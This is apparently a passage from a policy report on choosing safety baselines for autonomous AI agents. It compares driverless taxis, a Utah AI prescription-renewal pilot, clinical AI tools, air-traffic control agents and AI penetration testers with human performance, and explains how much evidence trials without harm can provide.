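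A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In the department's public workshops, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood this. Crash statistics cover all drivers, so analysts have to estimate the careful driver's record. Suppose human drivers injure 4 people per million miles, and impaired or distracted drivers cause 40 percent of those injuries while driving 10 percent of the miles. The other drivers cause 60 percent of the injuries over 90 percent of the miles, so their rate is 4 × 0.6/0.9, or about 2.7 per million. Removing the impaired or distracted drivers' injuries but not their miles would give 2.4 and set the standard too high.

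The draft avoids this calculation by describing behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The department rejected a numerical target partly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. It also noted that some local collision records are unreliable and that crash figures arrive too late to inform a decision to authorise a vehicle. British officials have already adapted the driving examiners' framework, initially to assess applications for commercial pilots.

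Judging behaviour has the advantage that an examiner can do it in a short trial. But a vehicle could pass every observed test and still have a rare fault that no human driver has, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry. The department expects careful behaviour to lead to fewer injuries, but it will need data from vehicles in service to confirm this.

The Act's two aims can also conflict. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year and injure 400 people, or 4 per million miles. Driverless taxis, which injure 3 people per million miles, then replace 10 million miles of human driving and attract 20 million miles of trips that people used to make by train. Annual road injuries rise from 400 to 90 × 4 + 30 × 3 = 450, even though each taxi is safer than the average driver. The Act does not specify whether "road safety" means the total number of injuries or the rate per mile.

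CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the consultation's closing date. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government planned to consult further so that it could make the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027.

### Positive risk balance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if it promises less total harm than human driving. The commission called this "a positive balance of risks" and accepted that some accidents would remain unavoidable.

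The phrase does not specify which harms to count or which drivers to compare with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that people usually state the test as a lower death rate than for comparable human-driven vehicles. It recommends also considering serious and minor injuries, the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and whether the risk falls more heavily on vulnerable road users. A national death rate would be a poor baseline for a shuttle that drives at 20 miles per hour and only through a city centre, where fatal crashes are rare but pedestrians are common.

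German regulations for automated vehicles set several different safety standards. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that one provision allows no significant danger to people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, which roughly means the vehicles must be as safe as human drivers. An annex to the same regulation calls for tests that can show the vehicles are safer than human-driven ones. Another provision forbids the vehicles to endanger life and limb at all, which would rule out any vehicle if a court took it literally. These rules also cover test permits, so a developer planning a trial cannot be sure whether to match human drivers, beat them or eliminate risk.

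The EU rules for driverless vehicles are more consistent. Like the UN rules for cars whose drivers must be ready to take over, they define an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU text, unlike the UN text, also ties the comparison to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Without that requirement, a car that drives only on motorways could benefit from being compared with human drivers on all roads, including more dangerous rural ones.

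### The French rule for railways

French engineers call their railway rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"). French transport law uses a version called GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("at least equivalent overall"). A 2003 decree applied GAME to urban metros and trams. The current decree, from 2017, requires any new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one or as comparable systems elsewhere. The requirement covers passengers, staff and other people, and takes account of improvements in good practice.

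STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the government body that supervises tramway safety, requires the existing system used for comparison to have run for at least two years without an accident or near-miss that revealed a safety defect. A new tramway therefore cannot open just because it is as safe as an unsatisfactory old one. By the same reasoning, a clinic whose staff had repeatedly missed dangerous drug interactions could not use its own record as the baseline for a prescription agent.

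The word "overall" allows an operator to make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another. But the French guide does not allow an operator to use a lower risk of hitting pedestrians to offset a higher risk of derailment, collision or fire, which can hurt many people at once. It also does not allow the operator to claim credit for passengers who give up driving. Roads are so much more dangerous than railways that this credit would allow each new railway to be less safe than the last.

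France now applies the rule to automated road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) tells operators to follow existing regulations and technical standards first, and to compare their system with an existing one only where none apply. The reference should normally be another automated system, so matching the safety of the buses on its route would not normally be enough for a driverless shuttle. If no suitable reference exists, the operator must carry out a detailed risk analysis. Every operator must also analyse its own route, because a system with a good safety record on one route may not be as safe on another.

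### Utah's memorandum on patient records

In May 2026, Utah's officials had to choose which practice to compare Doctronic's prescription agent with when they considered whether it should have to see a patient's full medical record. The agent relied on the patient's answers and a record of medicines that pharmacies had dispensed. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that a full record could reveal much more, such as falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

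The office then argued that requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting medication do not meet. Emergency and urgent-care doctors often prescribe without a complete history. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Clinicians in ordinary practices work through queues of requests, often with little review of each. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed.

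This argument shows that renewals with limited information are common, but not that they are safe. The memorandum gives no rate of harm for any of these channels and notes that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. It also doesn't estimate how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have used each channel. If most would have gone to a regular doctor who had their records, an emergency department is the wrong comparison.

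The office conceded that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's AI has neither advantage. The office also acknowledged that past records matter most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot does. The closest remaining comparisons are telehealth and the queue in an ordinary practice, but a clinician working through a queue can usually open the patient's record if something looks wrong.

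The office argued that the remaining risk was small because physicians would review every renewal in phase one and because the list of permitted drugs was restricted. But physicians would review renewals before dispensing only in that first phase. The office also wrote that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet later in the same memorandum it proposed laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban would need current results on file, and patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These precautions are sensible, but they undermine the claim that the list excludes the drugs for which records matter most.

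The office also counted harm from patients not taking their medicines, citing an estimate of about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. This adds a comparison with no service, which is fair for someone who cannot get an appointment before their tablets run out. But the estimate covers everyone who fails to take medicine as prescribed, including people who stop because of side effects or cost. Faster renewals would help only some of them, and the memorandum includes no estimate of how many.

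The office considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C:** The pilot would continue without a new condition on records.

It recommended Option B because it judged that Option A would add little safety, that the AI would have about as much information as several ordinary channels, and that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risk. It also warned that Option A could exclude patients without a regular doctor, and cited an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those patients could still use the service under Option A if they accepted the free appointment, so the share excluded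 would probably be much smaller.

Option B would also produce data on why patients decline to share their records. That could help officials remove obstacles to sharing, but it would not show whether these patients suffer more harm. Even comparing their outcomes with those of patients who share their records could mislead, because patients who agree to share may be healthier or more careful.

The extra conditions for blood thinners and diuretics are therefore the strongest part of the proposal. They require some clinical information where missing it could be most dangerous, and let patients on lower-risk drugs decline. Option B would be hard to justify without them, because the comparison with ordinary channels doesn't show that the missing information is harmless.

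### Whether matching a poor baseline is enough

In the invented clinic, rejecting the agent because it is worse than a careful clinician would leave the clinic's rate at 7 per 10,000, when using the agent would lower it to 5. People who favour comparison with existing practice argue that this harms patients by holding the agent to a standard the clinic does not meet.

STRMTG would reply that a bad record cannot justify another bad system. Comparing the agent with the clinic's current rate of 7 harmed patients per 10,000 also rewards the clinic for tolerating two hurried clinicians. If the clinic could hire the pharmacist instead, its rate would fall to 3, so using the agent would harm 2 more patients per 10,000 than hiring the pharmacist.

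The disagreement is therefore partly about what the clinic will do if it rejects the agent. The right baseline is 3 if the clinic has money and a candidate for the pharmacist's job, but 7 is more realistic if it has been advertising the job for two years. A short trial against the baseline of 7 is easier to defend than permanent use, because the clinic can keep looking for a pharmacist.

Public opinion favours stricter standards. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises research in which most people rated their own driving as above average, so "safer than the average driver" did not sound safe to them. In another study it cites, people would accept automated vehicles only if they were substantially safer than human drivers. These preferences matter on public roads, where bystanders cannot opt out, but they do not determine which standard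 would prevent the most injuries.

### When a lower total hides more harm to one group

Suppose 90,000 of the clinic's 100,000 requests come from patients who are fluent in English, and 10,000 from patients who are not. The clinic now harms 7 people per 10,000 requests in both groups, or 70 people in all. The agent would harm 4 per 10,000 requests from fluent patients (36 people) and 14 per 10,000 from the others (14 people). The total would fall from 70 to 50, but the risk would double for patients who are not fluent, who already find it hardest to complain.

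A positive risk balance that counts only the total would allow this. The Department for Transport's draft principles would probably not allow the equivalent on the roads, because under them self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, but the draft doesn't specify how much. The German commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but that rule covers how a car should act in an unavoidable crash and doesn't settle how to compare accident rates.

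One objection to protecting every group separately is that a small group could block a change that helps everyone else. It is also hard to check whether each group is protected. A trial of 5,000 requests would include about 500 from patients who are not fluent. At the agent's rate of 14 per 10,000, the expected number of them harmed would be less than one, so the trial could easily miss a doubled risk.

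In this example, the clinic can avoid the conflict by letting the agent handle only fluent patients' requests and leaving the rest to clinicians. The expected number of people harmed would then be 36 + 7 = 43, which is lower than if the agent handled everyone's requests. Patients who are not fluent would still face a higher risk than the others, which is unfair, so the clinic should also improve the service they receive.

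### Whether new kinds of error should count for more

An agent may harm fewer people than clinicians do but harm them in unfamiliar ways. It might confuse two patients with similar names, or misread a photograph of a label in a way no pharmacist would. Some people would give these errors extra weight because staff have not learned to look for them and every copy of the agent may repeat them. The agent may also harm patients who would have been safe under the old practice.

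However, giving extra weight to new kinds of error can lead to more harm. Suppose that 3 of the agent's 5 harmful errors per 10,000 are new in kind and that the organisers count each of those twice. The agent's score becomes 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, which is worse than the clinic's 7, so they reject it. More patients are then harmed, and the familiarity of the errors does not make their injuries less serious.

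It makes more sense to count equal injuries equally but report new kinds of error separately. A new kind of error suggests that the measured rate may not last, since a software update or an unusual group of patients could make that error much more common. Organisers can apply a stricter stopping rule to such errors without giving the resulting injuries extra weight. The French ban on offsetting derailments has a different justification, which is that a single derailment can injure hundreds of people.

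### Comparing the agent alone or with its supervisor

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that testing an AI agent by itself can make it look more dangerous than it is in use. In his example, a laboratory researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the researcher alone. An assistant that fails a 70 percent pass mark could therefore still make the laboratory safer.

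The calculation depends heavily on the researcher and the assistant missing hazards independently. Radpour acknowledges that people who rely too much on an AI system may miss the same things it does. Suppose the researcher becomes less watchful and misses 60 percent of the hazards that the assistant has missed. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent, which is hardly better than the researcher alone. If the researcher misses more than two-thirds of those hazards, adding the assistant makes the laboratory more dangerous.

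Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor nuisance. That is reasonable for an assistant that only gives warnings, but not for a prescription agent, which can harm patients when it wrongly refuses.

The best comparison is between the whole service with the agent and the whole service without it, under the supervision that will apply. In Utah's pilot, that means evaluating the AI and a physician together in phase one, but the AI alone for most renewals in phase three. A good result for the pair in phase one is therefore weak evidence about phase three, unless the organisers also count the mistakes that physicians caught.

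## What measured comparisons have found

Comparing a service with and without an agent requires two sets of cases, and each way of getting them can make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Five ways to compare

The most reliable design randomly assigns requests, clinicians or whole clinics to the agent or to ordinary practice. The two groups then differ, on average, only in who handles the requests. But a clinician who sees the agent check kidney function may start doing the same for other patients, which improves ordinary practice and hides part of the agent's benefit. Assigning whole clinics mostly avoids this, but with only ten clinics in each group, one careless clinic can distort the result. Staff usually know which group they are in, and may report the agent's mistakes more readily than their own.

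In a staggered introduction, or "stepped-wedge" trial, every clinic starts without the agent and the organisers switch clinics over in random order, perhaps two each month. Clinics are easier to recruit because all of them eventually get the agent. But most of the agent's cases come late in the trial, so analysts can mistake other changes over time for its effect. If new pharmacy software had already cut harmful renewals from 8 to 6 per 10,000, analysts who simply compared results before and after the switch would credit the agent with the improvement. They can instead compare clinics within the same month, but that doesn't help much if the agent's own software changes halfway through.

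A historical baseline uses existing records of human work. These records are cheap to use and often extensive, but organisations seldom record people's mistakes as thoroughly as an agent's. If a clinic logged 4 harmful prescription renewals per 10,000 last year and the trial's reviewers find 8 per 10,000, the agent may be more dangerous than the clinic's staff, or the reviewers may be checking more thoroughly than the clinic did.

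In a shadow comparison, the agent and the clinician get the same cases, so neither has easier patients, but when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which was right.

A professional examination can include emergencies that might not occur in a field trial for years. Its weakness is that examiners designed it for people, so it leaves out abilities that every human candidate has. A driving test, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a horse.

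### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, have the best-documented safety record of any agent that could kill someone. The cars drive themselves, although remote staff can advise them. Most of the record comes from commercial service after years of testing, so it is weak evidence of the risk in the early trials.

The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval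 87 to 99 percent). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo.

The human crash figures were matched to the types of vehicle and road and to the places where Waymo operated. Location matters a great deal. In later figures from Waymo, the human benchmark for crashes causing serious injury or death is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A fleet that drove mainly in Phoenix would look very safe compared with the San Francisco average even if it drove no better than human drivers in Phoenix. Road type matters because the driverless cars did not yet use freeways, where human drivers crash less often per mile. Including freeway driving in the human figures would have made people look safer than they are on city streets.

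Under-reporting is harder to correct. Drivers never report about half of crashes, and about a third of injury crashes, to the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Waymo, by contrast, had to report even minor scrapes to the federal regulator. Kusano and colleagues therefore added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, so their results depend partly on that estimate.

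### An independent check of Waymo's record

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the estimate by removing minor incidents from Waymo's total. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, they read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion. They counted "maybe" as yes, which worked against Waymo.

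Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

That interval accounts for chance but not for the researchers' choice of which crashes to count, which has a much larger effect. The table shows three different crash counts from the study, each divided by the same 50 million miles.

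| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash on a public road, however minor | 372 | 7.4 | 83 percent higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68 percent lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88 percent lower |

The first row is unfair because it compares Waymo's scratches with crashes that people considered serious enough to report. The other two rows clearly favour Waymo. To check their judgements of which crashes were reportable, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records for all the companies in the data. They found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest, so the judgements were reasonable but imperfect.

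Injury counts are less affected by this problem. Waymo's cars were in 14 crashes with a known injury, a rate 81 percent below the rate for human drivers. In another seven crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. Even if someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's rate would be 0.42 per million miles, still about 72 percent below the human rate of roughly 1.5.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco figure, and the study's injury data support this. More than half of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco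 was about 76 percent lower, but that figure is based on only about five crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

### What the driving comparisons leave open

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare in these data. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. The comparison for cyclist crashes is also uncertain. Teoh and colleagues counted three, a rate 19 percent above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62 percent below the human rate to well over three times that rate. Waymo's own update, which covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026, reports 86 percent fewer cyclist crashes with injuries. The larger sample makes that figure more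 informative, but outside researchers have not yet checked it in the same way.

The matching also leaves out speed limits. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. That could mean Waymo drove mostly on slow streets, where severe crashes are less likely. Nobody can calculate crash rates by speed limit because neither Waymo's mileage nor the human mileage is broken down that way.

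Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because fewer people are present to be injured in a crash. Thirty-one of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Teoh and colleagues accept that this effect can benefit the public, but note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

Critics have focused on who produced the evidence. Gizmodo objected that much of the data comes from Waymo, that Waymo employees co-wrote many of the papers, and that the company's cars had driven in easier conditions than most people face. Waymo replied that the papers had been peer-reviewed and that researchers could get the raw data. The Bloomberg article *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) concluded that nobody knows yet. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered that Waymo's cars endanger people 80 to 90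 percent less often on a wide range of measures.

The IIHS study answers much of the criticism about authorship, and Waymo welcomed it as confirmation of its own research. But the study uses mileage figures that Waymo supplied, because companies don't have to report them. The evidence on injuries favours The Argument's position in the cities where Waymo already operates. Zipper's doubts remain reasonable for fatal crashes and for other companies.

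*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise had stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Human baselines can vary widely by source. The study's figures for human ride-hail drivers ranged from about 15 to 50 crashes per million miles.

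When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can still compare the types of crashes its cars have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to the federal regulator. For example, if driverless cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper's results agree with Waymo's, but this method can't show whether a company's cars crash more often overall than human drivers do.

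### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest medical comparison tested AI Consult, a much less independent system built on an OpenAI language model. It runs in the background while a clinician at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, records a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must look at a red warning but can then ignore it. AI Consult cannot prescribe or order anything, so it is a warning system rather than an agent.

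*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records of more than 5,000 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Researchers from OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

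Both groups worked over the same period, so a change of season or a new treatment guideline would have affected them equally. But clinicians without the tool could learn from colleagues who had it, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

Another bias runs the other way and can exaggerate any improvement in safety. AI Consult also warns clinicians about gaps in their notes, and the raters judged each visit from the notes. A clinician might ask two patients about allergies but, without a reminder, record only one answer. A rater may then mark the other visit as an error, although both patients received the same care. Better notes are still useful in themselves.

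Patients' reports were less conclusive. About 3.8 percent of those treated with AI Consult later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a real reduction in errors may barely change this figure.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. Managers trained clinicians, encouraged them to use it and followed up on ignored warnings. A clinic that switched it on without this support might see less improvement. PATH, a global health organisation, has since set up a randomised trial at Penda to measure patient outcomes. Those results would be much stronger evidence of safety than ratings of notes.

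### AMIE's conversations with patients

Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, has more freedom than AI Consult because it talks to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested it with 100 adults who had booked urgent primary care appointments. In the days before the visit, each patient described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE chose the questions and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, but it did not treat anyone.

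A human supervisor watched each of AMIE's conversations live and could stop it under rules set in advance, for example if a patient seemed to be in danger. No supervisor had to stop a conversation. That is reassuring, but even if one in 50 of AMIE's conversations were dangerous, there would be about a 13 percent chance of seeing none in 100.

The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it could not measure whether the chat changed anyone's health. The researchers instead checked patients' records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 percent. However, the doctors had seen AMIE's output before the appointment and may sometimes have adopted its suggestion, so the final diagnosis was not necessarily an independent check.

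Clinicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness or safety of the treatment plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. With 100 patients, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the two are equally safe. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patients, but the comparison is fair in that respect because AMIE would lack an examination in ordinary use too.

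### Controllers' examinations for air traffic agents

Project Bluebird, the British air traffic research partnership, has given its agents the tests that human trainees take. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that control aircraft in a simulator without a human approving each instruction. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. Falcon plans a route for each aircraft, then uses an optimisation program to adjust the routes repeatedly until it finds a good combination.

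The tests come from a five-month basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Each agent controlled three 30-minute simulated sessions in fictional airspace. The developers had no access to these sessions beforehand but could practise on about 30 others. An instructor watched each session and wrote a report, and a separate assessor then gave a final grade in each subject. A candidate must be satisfactory in every subject to pass.

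| Subject | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed in January, and an improved Hawk failed again in August because of its safety grade. The assessors' comments record no breach by either agent of the minimum distance between aircraft, which is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But controllers must also give instructions that remain safe if they say nothing further. For example, if one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another, a controller could let it climb and plan to stop it two minutes later, but the two could collide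 if the radio fails. NATS teaches trainees to clear the climbing aircraft only to a level at least 1,000 feet below the other until they have passed.

The agents sometimes relied on things going to plan. The assessors noted six occasions when Hawk had not ensured separation and one when it gave an unsafe instruction. They also noted several situations in which Falcon did not ensure safety. Falcon tends to look for the most efficient path, which can leave less margin if a pilot is slow or the wind changes.

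Hawk improved in the other subjects because of the examiners' written feedback. In January, for example, some aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, one by a wide margin. The developers changed Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. If the August test used the same three sessions, part of the improvement may come from what the developers had learned about those sessions, and new sessions would be a better test.

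The grades seem fairly reliable. In a separate exercise, at least seven instructors scored each of 19 sessions, some run by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The instructors agreed about as much on agents as on trainees. But with that level of agreement, one instructor's mark for one session is still a rough measure, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor review all three reports.

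The simulator is also close to the one trainees use. When the researchers replayed trainees' instructions in it, at least 92 percent of aircraft in each test differed from the original runs by amounts that instructors considered too small to change the exercise. The researchers checked the rest by hand.

But the examination covers only part of a controller's job. The agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots by radio, and the researchers left out communication and human factors such as recovering from a mistake. The study also doesn't report how many trainees pass the same tests, so it compares the agents with a required standard, not with trainees' actual results. Passing would have completed only the first stage of training, well short of a controller's licence.

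By January 2026, the project had not yet run its planned shadow trial on live traffic. Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim, and the software's connection to live data was in development. They did not yet claim to have shown that the simulator was accurate enough for its intended uses.

### Security testers on a live university network

AI security agents have been tested on a real network, under closer supervision than most software agents get. In the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The organisation had agreed to the test, as it would for any professional security check.

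The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine real weaknesses, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. Nine of the ten professionals scored lower, although most of them beat the existing agents in the study. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

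An agent with this task could interrupt services or expose private data, so the researchers watched it in real time and could stop it. The university's IT staff knew about the test and, when their defences flagged a participant's action, could approve it rather than block it as they would for a real intruder. This made the trial safer but less realistic, because participants didn't have to avoid being caught.

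The researchers also scored only about ten hours of each participant's work, whereas a commercial test often lasts a week or two. A short test may favour an agent that can search many computers at once over a person who needs time to understand an unfamiliar network. With only ten professionals, the ranking depends heavily on who volunteered.

The score combined the difficulty and seriousness of the weaknesses found, so it measured the participants' skill, and a tester could score well while causing disruption. A trial of agent safety would also need to count service interruptions and actions outside the permitted network, for both the agents and the professionals.

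### Which results measure harm

| System | What it could do | Compared with | What the study mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Drive alone, with remote advice | Police records of local drivers | Crashes and injuries |
| AI Consult | Warn a clinician | Clinicians without it | Errors in care, as rated by physicians |
| AMIE | Question patients and suggest diagnoses | Doctors' plans for the same patients | Agreement with the final diagnosis, and ratings of plans |
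| Hawk and Falcon | Control simulated aircraft | The standard for trainee controllers | Examination grades |
| ARTEMIS | Search a live network under supervision | Ten professionals | Points for weaknesses found |

Only the Waymo studies give a usable comparison of harm. Utah's published agreement rates for prescription renewals don't, and neither do AMIE's results. Penda asked patients how they were, but its clear result is about errors. A 13 percent fall in treatment errors might prevent many injuries or hardly any, depending on how dangerous the errors that AI Consult catches are.

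## How much safety evidence a trial can produce

Most trials of AI agents measure errors or agreement because serious harm is too rare to count. A trial can easily end without harming anyone, and its organisers must then work out how dangerous the agent could still be.

### What a trial without harm proves

Suppose the prescription agent has the same probability p of harming a patient at every renewal, and that one renewal does not affect another. The chance of no harm in one renewal is 1 − p, so the chance of no harm in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the harm rate that would leave only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

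(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is called the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the 3 becomes 4.6.

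| Renewals without harm | Highest plausible rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | Utah's first phase |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Utah's first two phases together |
| 6,000 | 5 in 10,000 | Six months at 1,000 renewals a month |
| 12,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | A year at the same pace |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | The number needed to show a rate this low |

If clinics now harm 4 patients per 10,000 renewals, a trial would need to run for more than six months without harming a patient to show that the agent is as safe. A year without harm could show this, and is the longest trial that Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows. But an agent with half the clinics' rate of harm would have only a 9 percent chance of completing the year's 12,000 renewals without harming anyone. One harmful renewal raises the upper bound on the agent's rate of harm from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is barely below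 4 in 10,000 when n is 12,000. A second raises it to 6.3/n, which is too high to show that the agent is as safe as the clinics.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only five of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and none is harmed, the harm rate in that group could still be as high as 45 percent by the exact formula.

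A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked carefully for harm. If the clinic hears about only half of its patients' injuries, 250 renewals without a reported injury are consistent with a true injury rate of up to about 2.4 percent. A two-month trial will also miss any injury that takes three months to appear.

Some patients will become ill no matter who renews their prescriptions. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* was a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size, so they added a comparison group of patients who had not taken the drug.

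### How many miles a driverless car needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate per mile) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

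Real cars will eventually be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate or prove an improvement.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
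| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes 80 percent "power", meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 percent. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in the two decades before 2013.

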